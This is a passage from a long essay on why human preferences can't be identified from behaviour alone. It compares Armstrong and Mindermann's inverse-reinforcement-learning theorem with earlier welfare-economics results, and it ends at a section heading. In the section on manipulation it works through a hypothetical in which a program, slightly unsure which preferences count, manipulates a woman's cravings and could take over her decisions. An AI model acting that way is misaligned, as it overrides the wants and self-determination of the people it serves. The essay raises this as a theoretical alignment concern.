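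Armstrong and Mindermann next argue that people disagree about what is rational. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky's subjects disagreed about the Allais problem, and Schuman and Ludwig found in 1983 that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An account of someone's biases would then reflect choices made by whoever wrote it as well as the person's policy. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

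These arguments make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. They show that the ordinary account is complex, but the policy is complex too, and the shortest program for the policy may already contain something like the ordinary account. If the smoker's brain computes how much he wants to abstain, and a craving then overrides the result, the shortest program that reproduces his behaviour might do the same. The degenerate accounts would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program and some extra code around it. Disagreement about rationality doesn't rule this out, since people can disagree about a question whose simple answer they haven't found. A long failed search doesn't rule it out either, though it is some evidence against it.

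The reversed account is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A programmer can write "take the smaller reward" as briefly as "take the larger reward", and can swap 1 and −1 without lengthening the program. Any advantage in length would depend on small details of the language. So even if the ordinary account were among the simplest, a simplicity rule would give little reason to believe that the man wants to abstain rather than to smoke. This argument supports the claim in the title of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper better than the conjecture does.

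A short program may still take too long for a human brain to run. The greedy account seems to have this problem, because its planner must compute the reward of every action to find the best one, and each computation runs the person's whole policy again. With a hundred actions, the policy runs a hundred times. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures of complexity that add running time, or its logarithm, to length. The indifferent account needs no change under these measures, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. For the greedy account, they assume that the planner receives the reward function as program code. A modified planner first checks whether that code has the form "run this policy and return 1 for the action it picks". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and takes that action, which is almost as fast as running the policy alone.

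Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward alone does not help either, because each degenerate account has one trivially simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three accounts. But one could then use the indifferent account in some states and the greedy one in others, and so divide the complexity in any proportion.

Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an earlier version of the simplicity argument. In a note introducing the post, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Machine-learning researchers usually favour simple models by regularisation, which penalises a model for features such as large parameters. Shah thinks the argument suggests that regularisation would fail too, but the argument doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation.

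### Prediction and help

Many readers will reply that all learning needs prior assumptions. Inferring from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow requires assuming that nature is fairly regular, yet people still do astronomy. Physicists also divide what they see into laws and initial conditions, though an unreasonable physicist could replace both with a list of everything that happens.

The difference is that data can correct a bad prior about the sunrise. In the smoker's case they can't. If two decompositions both predict the policy $\pi$ with certainty, Bayes' rule gives

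$$\frac{P(p, R \mid \pi)}{P(p', R' \mid \pi)} = \frac{P(p, R)}{P(p', R')}.$$

Learning everything the man does leaves the relative probability of the ordinary and reversed accounts unchanged. An observer who started with even odds between them will still have even odds.

For many purposes this doesn't matter. A tobacco company that wants to forecast its sales can use any of the five accounts, just as an engineer can build a bridge with either of two physical theories that agree on the result of every possible experiment. But the smoker's friend needs to know which are the wants and which are the mistakes, because the friend intends to serve the wants and prevent the mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes this contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. When we attribute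 preferences to a person, we also aim to satisfy those preferences.

Christiano had made a similar point about machines. Machine learning usually judges a model by its accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only enables a machine to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are errors. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair", and he sees no reason to expect it to be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. A crude error model is good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving between two places, but he doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company.

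*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, or may have wanted to finish even later than they did and overestimated it. We readily choose the first explanation because we know that people tend to underestimate how long things take. An observer who assumed only random errors would have no reason to choose it.

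### Normative assumptions

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a bias towards simplicity, that they haven't learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and describe them as beliefs about which rewards are more likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Two examples are that nobody wants to fail at everything and that an irrelevant number shouldn't affect what someone pays for wine.

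Shared assumptions don't always lead to a single explanation of behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people gave several explanations for a few actions they saw in a simple setting. A statistical model that allowed for false beliefs and short-sightedness produced the same range of explanations and predicted how plausible people would find each one.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a few obvious assumptions might be enough to separate preferences from irrationality. If someone picks up a knife and makes a sandwich rather than stabbing himself, for example, that one case should rule out the reversed reading of his preferences. Armstrong replied that it is easy to exclude any particular reward function, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He argued that an observer who added enough examples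 to exclude them all would in effect have written out the person's preferences by hand. The commenter thought that learning from examples would generalise better than this. They didn't resolve the disagreement, and the theorem doesn't either, because it implies only that some assumption is necessary.

In a narrow setting, fairly modest assumptions can give exact answers. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating somebody who isn't having one and $1 - c$ the loss from missing one. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. If the doctor starts treating at 10 per cent, an observer can infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An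 observer learns nothing about $c$ from clear-cut cases, because every doctor would decide them the same way.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove that an observer can recover $c$ exactly from some doctors who don't follow the best rule. For example, the doctor might ignore part of the medical record and choose the best rule that uses the rest. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell restrict the ways the doctor can fall short. They also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. That excludes the reversed account, in which the doctor wants to harm patients but chooses so badly that he saves them. No record of the doctor's decisions could confirm this assumption, though hardly anyone would object to it.

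### Assuming one planner

An observer can rule out some explanations of behaviour, but not others, by assuming that people all plan in the same way and differ only in what they want. Suppose the smoker has a sister who also has cravings but never smokes. They can't share the indifferent planner, because it would give them both the same policy. But they could share a greedy planner, if he gets a reward for doing what he does and she gets one for doing what she does. Reversing whichever planner they share, along with both their rewards, also leaves their behaviour unchanged.

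Shah and colleagues studied a closely related assumption, that one person uses the same planner for similar tasks. They point out that an observer of a perfectly rational person could still conclude that the person is trying to minimise the opposite reward. A machine that maximised this inferred reward would bring about the worst possible outcome for the person.

They therefore add a further assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward in some tasks. Either assumption excludes the reversed account, but assuming near-optimality is risky in the smoker's case. He always gets what he wants on the greedy account and fails during every craving on the ordinary one, so an observer who assumes near-optimality will tend to conclude that he enjoys smoking.

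Known rewards are more helpful here. If we know the man wants to keep his job and see him leave an important meeting to smoke, we have evidence that cravings can override his other goals. This assumes that we know he wants to keep his job, and that his planner treats the job and the cigarettes alike. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may well have different biases in different parts of their lives.

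### Asking the smoker

Asking a man what he wants may seem more sensible than studying his behaviour at such length. If he says that he wishes he could stop, most people would accept that as the answer.

But his answer is also behaviour. Christiano's lookup table includes what the person would say in reply to any question, and so does the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. All five accounts are consistent with the man saying he wants to stop. On the greedy account, he gets a reward for saying it, perhaps because it pleases his doctor. On the reversed account, he wants to smoke but misreports this, just as he gets everything else wrong when he is calm. To treat his statement as evidence for the ordinary account, we have to assume that what he says reflects what he wants more reliably than his other actions do.

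This is a good assumption in many cases, and it is much easier to defend than a theory of the man's entire psychology. But an observer who trusts what people say still needs some way to decide which statements to trust. The man may say on Monday that he wants to stop and on Friday, with a cigarette in his hand, that life is short and he enjoys it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people that their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they most often changed the choices to fit the rule, but in more than a third of cases they left the conflict as it was.

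Learning rewards from people's comparisons, like Skalse and colleagues' result, depends on an assumption about how people answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines which assumed rules for answering would identify the reward given unlimited comparisons. Its theoretical comparison sets aside whether people can be influenced to follow those rules.

### Looking inside Alice

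A policy records what a person does but not how the brain produces it. Two people with the same policy could have different thoughts, and an observer who could inspect those thoughts might be able to tell the two people apart. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this possibility in an appendix about a poker player called Alice.

Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. If she calls, the stronger hand wins the money, and if she folds, Bob wins. Alice calls.

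She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet her call is rational in both cases because her beliefs differ along with her wants.

Now suppose we can read her program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We could not tell these apart from the single call, but once we read the code, the first seems to belong to somebody who wants money and the second to somebody who wants to lose to Bob.

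It has done so only if the parts of the program are labelled correctly. A variable labelled as her chance of winning might hold her chance of losing, and then a program that calls when the variable is below a half would be trying to win. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the symbol-grounding problem. It is worse with a human Alice, because neurons don't have labels. A neuroscientist could find out what makes a certain group of cells fire, but would still have to decide whether their activity represents wanting, expecting or dreading.

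Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we would watch Alice in other situations, such as a hand in which she can see Bob's cards. If she then folds a winning hand, it looks as if she wants him to win. This inference works because we assume she isn't trying to defeat her own purposes. Without that assumption, the reversed account fits her play in those hands too.

Even knowing an agent's whole program sometimes doesn't settle what the agent wants. Armstrong's post describes an agent that presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to pressing a second button, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. The program contains nothing else. One could say that the agent wants to press the first button and X coerces it, that it wants to press the second and X frees it from a constraint, or that X changes what it enjoys. An observer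 who favours one of these descriptions must do so on grounds outside the program.

### Preferences under manipulation

Propaganda, drugs and brain surgery are human versions of button X, and a person's policy covers what they would do after any of these. A company could show somebody a manipulative advertisement, observe that the person buys the product, and conclude that the person likes it. The purchase is consistent with that conclusion, but also with the advertisement having overridden what the person wants.

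In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a decomposition can express the difference. An action overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret by that function. If a drug made the smoker crave cigarettes all day, it would be an override under the ordinary account but not under the greedy one, which rewards him for smoking whenever he craves. The definition is useful only after someone has chosen a decomposition on other grounds.

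They also warn that a small doubt about the right decomposition can lead a machine to manipulate people. Suppose a program assigns a 99 per cent probability to the view that only a woman's original wants count, and 1 per cent to the view that whatever she pursues after manipulation is what she really wants. If the program leaves her alone, she achieves a value of 10. It could instead make her crave something very easy to get, which would be worth 100 if the new craving counts and 9.5 if only her original wants do. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the program would do it.

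If the woman isn't fully rational, even a program with an exact model of her preferences could gain by taking over her decisions and making them better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their framework has no notion of self-determination that would count against this.

### Whether there is a right decomposition

The theorem shows that behaviour fits many decompositions, but one of them could still be true. It therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that opens Armstrong's post, that humans have no values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. The smoker may want very much to stop, and may know it, even if no record of his behaviour could prove it to an observer who assumes nothing.

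It is also possible that no decomposition is true, because brains didn't evolve as a reward function with a planner attached. Christiano thinks the most likely principled account of what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what a person who wants help is asking for. He thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that inverse reinforcement learning and the training of AI systems on human feedback both assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Armstrong and Mindermann start from that assumption, so their proof can't test it.

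Armstrong then worked on supplying the missing assumptions. The summary of *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his research agenda, describes a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which an AI system does most of the inference about preferences. People have to provide its assumptions, definitions and learning method.

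## The earlier versions of the result in welfare economics

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that the general problem of inferring the rewards of an agent of unknown rationality had received little attention. That was true of inverse reinforcement learning, but welfare economists had faced the problem about ten years earlier. Experiments on framing and preference reversal had shown that people's choices can contradict one another, and economists who wanted to base policy on choices had to decide which choices to trust. Between 2006 and 2008 several concluded that they couldn't do so without assumptions beyond the choices themselves. Some found that choices don't show what is best for people even if everyone chooses perfectly.

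### Death and cake

Kőszegi and Rabin ask what choices reveal about how well off people are when they face different sets of options. Economists usually assume that an apple gives someone the same satisfaction whatever else was on offer. Kőszegi and Rabin drop this assumption because someone tempted by sweets may enjoy the apple less.

They give the extreme example of a woman who always chooses cake over a painful early death. Let $u(x \mid X)$ be her utility from choosing $x$ when the options are $X$, and suppose that

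$$u(\text{death} \mid \{\text{death}\}) > u(\text{cake} \mid \{\text{cake, death}\}) > u(\text{death} \mid \{\text{cake, death}\}).$$

The first inequality means that she would be happiest if death were unavoidable, and the second means that she takes the cake whenever she can. She is rational, but none of her choices can reveal the first inequality, because she has nothing to choose when death is the only option.

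An observer might offer her a choice between the two situations. She would pick the one with cake. But this offer gives her a way to avoid death, and she would be happiest with no way to avoid it. More complicated offers fail for the same reason.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) vary the example so that an official must impose either death or cake on the woman. Her choices when both are available don't show which she would rather have imposed on her. They call this the impossibility of Skinnerian welfare economics, after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who tried to explain behaviour without referring to mental states.

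Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) state the general result in *Choices, situations, and happiness*. Whatever choices a person makes across a collection of situations, and whichever of those situations we pick, there is a utility function under which all the choices are perfectly rational and the person is happiest in the situation we picked.

They had earlier called this theorem "mathematically trivial", and it is easy to prove. We can give the person a utility of 1 for whatever she chooses in each situation and 0 for everything else, then add 1 to the utility of every option in the situation that is supposed to be best. Her choices are still the best available in every situation, but she gets 2 in that situation and 1 in all the others. This works because her choices show how she ranks the options within a situation, but not how those options compare with options in other situations. The translator's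 friend had a similar difficulty working out whether a good night's sleep would make the translator better off.

Kőszegi and Rabin accept that an early death is bad for people, but they point out that we know this from common sense rather than from choices. Economists can recover their usual conclusions by assuming that a person's satisfaction with an option doesn't depend on what else was available. Choices can count against this assumption, because a rational person for whom it held would never switch between two options when a third appeared. But choices can't confirm it, because someone who never switches in this way might still be happier with fewer options.

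### Generosity and envy

Kőszegi and Rabin think the usual assumption is good enough for most of economics. It is harder to defend when people's choices affect others. Suppose a man always splits $10 equally with a stranger when he could keep it all. He may enjoy sharing, or he may share only to avoid feeling guilty, in which case he would be happier without the opportunity.

Bernheim gives a formula that covers the second possibility:

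$$u(x \mid X) = f(x) - \alpha\left[\max_{y \in X} g(y) - g(x)\right].$$

Here $f$ measures how much the man likes an outcome, $g$ measures how virtuous it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of his guilt when he passes up a more virtuous option. Let $f$ be the number of dollars he keeps, let $g$ be 1 for sharing and 0 for keeping everything, and let $\alpha$ be 20. If he can choose, sharing gives him 5 and keeping everything gives him 10 − 20 = −10, so he shares. If somebody hands him $10 that he can't share, he gets 10.

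When guilt is this strong, the man always picks the most virtuous option, so the term in brackets is zero and his well-being is $f$. His choices reveal $g$, which in this case has no effect on his well-being, and reveal nothing about $f$. Because he always maximises $g$, his choices also satisfy the axioms of revealed preference, so they would pass an economist's test for consistency.

Kőszegi and Rabin apply the same reasoning to envy. In a 1989 survey by Loewenstein and colleagues, people said they would be less satisfied with the settlement of a dispute if the other side got more, even when their own payment was the same. But the experiments that Charness and Rabin reported in 2002 might suggest that people don't mind coming out behind, because most subjects would rather have $11 while a stranger got $25 than have $10 each.

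These findings don't conflict if people dislike having less than someone else but would feel even worse about hurting that person to avoid it. The experiments measured what people do when they are responsible for the outcome, while survey respondents said how they would feel about an outcome they hadn't chosen. The 2002 paper implicitly treated the choices as better evidence than the survey answers. Kőszegi and Rabin, one of whom co-wrote it, call that conclusion unwarranted.

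An official might try to avoid these questions by giving people whatever they would have chosen. Bernheim shows that this can be justified by assuming that people are equally well off with an outcome whether they or the official choose it from the same options. But this assumption rules out any relief at not being responsible for the decision, and that relief is what would make the guilty man better off.

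### Preferences that don't guide choices

Bernheim discussed this argument in his 2008 Schumpeter Lecture, then considered people who fail to choose what they prefer. He described a theory of choice as having three parts: a set of objectives, a preference ranking for each objective, and a process that turns the rankings into choices. A person may have one objective or several conflicting ones. When there is only one, the process corresponds to Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, and the ranking corresponds to the reward function.

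Economists who know the process can often work backwards from choices to preferences. If they don't know it, they have to decide which processes to consider. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of processes they consider possible and $C$ the person's choices. The preferences that could explain the choices are then

$$\Pi(\Gamma, C) = \{P : \text{some process in } \Gamma \text{ turns } P \text{ into } C\}.$$

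This set grows as they allow more processes. Bernheim says that without any restriction on the processes, identifying preferences is an insurmountable problem.

Bernheim gives two examples. In one, a person's well-being follows one ranking of the options, but their choices follow an unrelated ranking. A man might be better off with tea and still order coffee every day, because coffee comes first in the ranking that determines his choices. His orders then reveal only that ranking. In the other example, a "masochistic" process picks the worst option instead of the best. Bernheim says that allowing such a process makes it possible to "stand any theory on its head".

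The second idea predates 2008. Rubinstein and Salant describe the same case, a man who always chooses what will make him least happy, and they credit it to comments on behavioural economics that Rubinstein published in 2006.

Bernheim admits that both examples are contrived and that readers may be happy to exclude them. But economists still have to decide which other processes to exclude, and they can't settle that by observing choices. Some of the uncertain cases are ordinary. In a model by Manzini and Mariotti, a person first eliminates categories of options and then picks a favourite from the rest. A dieter might rule out everything fried and then order the tastiest dish left. Given the same choice of dish, one economist could call taste the dieter's preference and the rule against fried food a psychological quirk, while another could say that the rule expresses what the dieter really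 wants.

Kőszegi and Rabin add that for any theory in which people make mistakes, a theory in which they are perfectly rational can make the same predictions and reach either the same conclusions about welfare or the opposite ones. For example, people who move to a richer neighbourhood may become less happy because they now earn less than their neighbours. They may have expected to go on comparing themselves with their old neighbours, in which case the move was a mistake. Or they may have known how they would feel but moved anyway, because letting envy decide where they lived would have bothered them even more.

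### Conflicting motives

Other economists dropped the assumption that a person has a single set of preferences. *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (Green and Hojman, 2007) explains choices as a compromise among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. This compromise can be pictured as the result of an election in which each preference is a ballot.

Rubinstein and Salant's traveller, who picks hotel C when only A and C are available but A when B is available too, fits this picture. Suppose the traveller has three motives, with different numbers of votes:

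| Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | A | B |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Each of the traveller's motives votes for its favourite available hotel. With all three available, A wins with 40 votes. If B is full, its 25 votes go to C, which beats A by 60 to 40. In the other two-hotel votes, A beats B and B beats C. The original account, on which the traveller likes C best but eliminates some hotels before choosing, predicts the same choices. On the voting account, the motives disagree about every pair of hotels, and there is no overall favourite until someone decides how much each motive matters to the traveller's well-being.

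Many sets of motives usually fit the same choices, so Green and Hojman characterise all of them and calculate upper and lower bounds on how much a change helps or harms the person. These bounds are conservative even when choices are perfectly consistent. Bernheim explains that if somebody always chooses x over y, the method implies only that most of the person's motives favour x. The other motives may be stronger, or matter more to the person's well-being. The choices show only that the motives might all favour x and can't all favour y.

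No record of choices could refute the general model. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, consider voting rules under which a winning option still wins if some motive comes to rank it higher. They prove that, under almost every such rule, any pattern of choices could come from some mix of motives.

A model that limits a person to two motives, such as greed and altruism, rules out many patterns of choice. With three options, for instance, two motives can't produce a cycle like that of the traveller who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The model is therefore testable, but choices that fit it don't show that the person has two motives.

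### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

The clearest case in Bernheim's lecture concerns people who change their minds as a reward gets closer. Economists often describe them with the β–δ model, which Laibson, O'Donoghue and Rabin popularised in the late 1990s. At each moment $t$, the person maximises

$$u(c_t) + \beta \sum_{k \ge 1} \delta^k u(c_{t+k}),$$

where $u(c_t)$ is the utility of what the person consumes at that moment. The factor δ is an ordinary discount factor. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate.

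Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 1, and a woman can have a reward worth 10 today or one worth 15 tomorrow. Tomorrow's reward is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9 to her now, so she takes the 10. If someone had asked her yesterday, when both rewards were in the future, she would have valued them at 6 and 9 and picked the 15.

Most people would say she gives in to temptation. On this account, she really values every day equally, but an irrational attraction to whatever is immediate, which economists call present bias, makes her take the 10. Taking it therefore leaves her 5 worse off.

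But her choices also fit an account on which she worries too much about the future. Suppose each day of delay really multiplies a reward's value by 0.6, so that a reward tomorrow has a weight of 0.6 and one the day after has a weight of 0.36. Anxiety, however, makes her give every future reward a weight of 0.6. On this account she is right to take the 10 today, since the 15 is worth only 9 to her. Her mistake was planning yesterday to wait, because the 10 was then worth 6 and the 15 was worth 0.36 × 15 = 5.4.

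In both accounts she acts on the same weights, 1 for today and 0.6 for every later day, so they predict the same choices in every situation. A friend who locked the reward away until tomorrow would help her if she suffers from present bias and harm her if she worries too much about the future.

Bernheim lists further accounts of the same behaviour. In one, a patient planner, who counts every day equally, bargains with a doer who cares only about today. The planner has 60 per cent of the bargaining power. Taking the 10 today is worth 10 to each of them. Waiting is worth 15 to the planner and nothing to the doer, which is 0.6 × 15 = 9 when weighted by bargaining power, so they take the 10. If they choose a day in advance, neither reward is immediate, so the doer doesn't care and the planner gets the 15. Bernheim remarks that the planner and the doer could be a married couple. Two people who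 are each consistent, but not equally patient, can make inconsistent choices together.

| Account of her choices | Which reward is better for her |
|---|---|
| She is too attracted to immediate rewards | 15 |
| She worries too much about distant days | 10 |
| A planner bargains with a doer | 15 for the planner, 10 for the doer |
| She has a separate self for each day | 10 for today's self, 15 for yesterday's and tomorrow's |
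| Resisting temptation is unpleasant | 15 if the 10 isn't available, otherwise 10 |

The entry for tomorrow's self assumes that she won't care about rewards she has already had. If she would treasure the memory of today's reward, she might also be glad to have taken the 10. No choice could reveal whether she cares about past rewards, because nobody can choose the past. Bernheim also describes an account with a separate self for every decision the woman might face, which can lead to yet other conclusions about what is good for all her selves.

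### Tests that can't settle the question

Some economists had suggested stating a model of mistakes precisely enough to test, and relying on its conclusions about welfare as long as people's choices didn't refute it. Bernheim objects that such tests can't distinguish between models that predict the same choices. If the β–δ model fit a million choices without exception, an economist who believes in present bias could use them to recommend locking people's savings away, while one who believes that people worry too much about the future could cite the same choices against the policy.

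It helps somewhat to assume that everyone chooses by the same kind of process, because this gives us a reason to prefer a process that can explain everybody's choices over one that can explain only some people's. Shah and colleagues later made a similar assumption about planners. Bernheim raises two objections to the assumption that people share a process. First, people may not all choose in the same way, and brain scans suggest that they don't. Second, an economist can relabel the parts of a theory for the whole population at once. If the β–δ model fits everyone, that could be because everyone has present bias or because everyone worries too much about the future.

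Bernheim doubts that neuroscience can settle this either. McClure and colleagues reported in 2004 that immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions of the brain. The region that responds to immediate rewards might be the source of an irrational temptation, or it might be the doer with whom the planner negotiates. Or a single self might use both regions to work out what a reward is worth. Scans can locate a motive, but he doesn't see how they could show whether it counts as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker player raises the same difficulty in labelling the parts of a program.

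Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful about asking people how happy they are. Bernheim replies that what people report may depend on their circumstances as well as their well-being. Suppose people rate their happiness from 1 to 7 and use 4 to mean "as happy as I normally am". If everyone's well-being rises permanently, the average answer will return to 4 once people get used to the improvement. A survey that finds no change in happiness as a country grows richer is therefore consistent with any effect of income on well-being. To learn more from it, a researcher has to assume something about how people use the scale.

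### What the machine-learning proof added

Armstrong and Mindermann first circulated their proof in 2017 and published it in 2018. The table compares it with the economists' arguments.

| Claim | Welfare economics, 2006–2008 | The machine-learning proof |
|---|---|---|
| Any preferences can fit any behaviour | Yes, if an unrelated ranking can dictate choice | Yes, if a planner can ignore the reward |
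| Preferences may be the opposite of what choices suggest | Yes, if a process can pick the worst option | Yes, by reversing both planner and reward |
| Even a rational person's choices don't show which set of options is best | Proved | Not discussed |
| Brain data need interpretation too | Argued | Argued in an appendix |
| A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem | Not argued | Partly proved, partly conjectured |
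| A helper who knows only the behaviour may do great harm | No numerical bound | A loss of at least half the worst possible |

The economists therefore already had the central result. Bernheim's unrelated ranking plays the same role as the planner that ignores its reward, and his "masochistic" process is a reversed planner. He describes these cases in a few sentences without stating a theorem, but the theorem takes only a line to prove once someone has thought of the cases.

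Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose rationally, so an observer knows which option is best in each situation but not which situation is best. Armstrong and Mindermann don't make this assumption, so their observer doesn't even know which option is best. The states in their model could include a record of the available options, but they don't consider people whose well-being depends on what they could have had. A program that removes temptations or makes decisions on somebody's behalf changes that person's options, so its designers would face Kőszegi and Rabin's problem even with a perfect model of the person's mistakes.

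The argument about simplicity is Armstrong and Mindermann's main addition. Bernheim mentions simplicity only in passing, as a possible reason to believe that everyone chooses by the same process. Kőszegi and Rabin rely on it more heavily in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, which imagines someone who has seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row and accepts worse odds to bet on tails. She might just enjoy betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin find it more plausible that she believes tails is "due", partly because this explanation is simpler and also applies to her other decisions.

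That is a good reason to explain her bets by a mistaken belief rather than an odd taste for betting on changes. But suppose the woman wants to lose, believes that tails is due, and always picks the bet she thinks is least likely to get her what she wants. This explanation is almost as short and applies just as widely. Kőszegi and Rabin exclude it by assuming that she would rather win than lose, so they need simplicity only to choose among the remaining explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows why they have to make that assumption before they can appeal to simplicity.

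The bound on a helper's losses also has no counterpart in the economists' work. Kőszegi and Rabin show that any situation could be the best one for a person, but they don't calculate how much worse off a badly informed official could leave that person.

### Few links between the two literatures

Armstrong and Mindermann seem to have reached the shared part of the result independently. They cite Samuelson's 1948 paper and call revealed preference an often acceptable approximation. They also note behavioural economists' criticism of it and cite prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people evaluate gains and losses. But they don't cite Kőszegi and Rabin, Bernheim, or Green and Hojman. They may still have read these economists, but they would have had little reason to leave out such close predecessors. Kőszegi and Rabin themselves wrote in 2008 that they knew of no earlier formal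 treatment of their argument.

Later machine-learning papers connect the fields in more general terms. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes revealed preference theory as similar in spirit to IRL and notes that experiments often find biases that simple reward functions can't explain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also relates IRL to revealed preference.

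*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies a case close to Bernheim's example. Most work on IRL assumes a constant discount factor, but psychologists have found that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. The paper shows that when people don't discount at a constant rate, IRL generally can't recover enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. Even if it could, someone would still face Bernheim's problem of deciding whether their way of discounting was a preference or a mistake.

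*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) connects more closely to welfare. It traces a line from McFadden's and Rust's models of choice, through Ziebart's version of IRL, to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The survey warns that training a system on people's preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a "structural interpretation", meaning that it corresponds to something in a model of why people choose as they do. If Bernheim is right, people's comparisons can't supply that interpretation by themselves, however many a developer collects.

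## How economists judge welfare without identified preferences

Governments ask economists whether a tax, a pension rule or a warning label would leave people better off, and economists have to answer even though choices alone don't identify anyone's preferences. Some add assumptions that let them infer people's tastes and mistakes together. Some rank options directly by what people choose and leave conflicts between choices unresolved. Others doubt that people whose choices conflict have coherent preferences, or that economists should measure well-being at all.

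### Reading tastes from mistaken bets

Kőszegi and Rabin think people's mistakes are regular enough for economists to identify them and then work out what people were trying to achieve. Their main example is a woman who bets on tails after a run of heads.

To find out what probability $p$ a person assigns to a coin landing tails, an economist tells her that a computer will draw a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and asks for the limit below which she would bet on tails. If $r$ is below her limit, she gets a bet that pays a dollar with probability $1-r$ if the coin lands tails. Otherwise she gets a bet that pays a dollar with probability $r$ if it lands heads. She expects to win the tails bet with probability $p(1-r)$ and the heads bet with probability $(1-p)r$. The tails bet is better exactly when $r < p$, so her best limit is $p$.

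Suppose she names 0.50 before she has seen any flips, 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails. These numbers are her beliefs if she prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one and a dollar is worth the same to her whichever side lands. The coin is fair, so the last two beliefs are wrong, and they can cost her money. If the computer draws 0.52 after six heads, she takes the tails bet, which wins 24 per cent of the time, instead of the heads bet, which wins 26 per cent.

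The economist now offers her two plans for the next flip. The first gives her blueberries if it is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and the second does the reverse. She prefers the first plan after six heads and the second after six tails, and she is indifferent when there have been no flips. Let $b$ and $h$ be the utilities of blueberries and huckleberries. After six heads, the first plan is worth $0.55b + 0.45h$ to her and the second is worth $0.45b + 0.55h$. The difference is $0.1(b-h)$, so she must like blueberries more. Someone who knew the true odds would be indifferent between the plans whichever fruit they liked, so in this case the economist can infer her preference only because she is mistaken about the odds. If the economist assumed instead that she enjoys betting on a change, her choices would reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers.

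The assumption about money is reasonable for coin flips, but it fails when a person already has something at stake in the outcome. An investor who owns shares may bet on a crash because she would need the money more after one, even if she thinks a crash is unlikely. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this limit. Aumann raised the same problem with the example of the man whose wife faces an operation.

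Kőszegi and Rabin extend the method to people who misjudge how they will feel later. Suppose a man would give up $6 of his retirement savings for a starter when he is hungry, and $4 for a main course when he isn't very hungry. If he judges each meal correctly in the state he is in, and savings are worth the same to him in both states, then the starter when he is hungry is worth more to him than the main course when he isn't. This calculation assumes we know when people judge correctly. For food, they trust the man's judgement of a state while he is in it. For impulsive purchases, they suggest that people may judge better when the impulse is absent. The choice of which state to trust can change the result, since craving and satiated subjects in the study of heroin users put different prices on the same future dose.

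### When two theories fit one mistake

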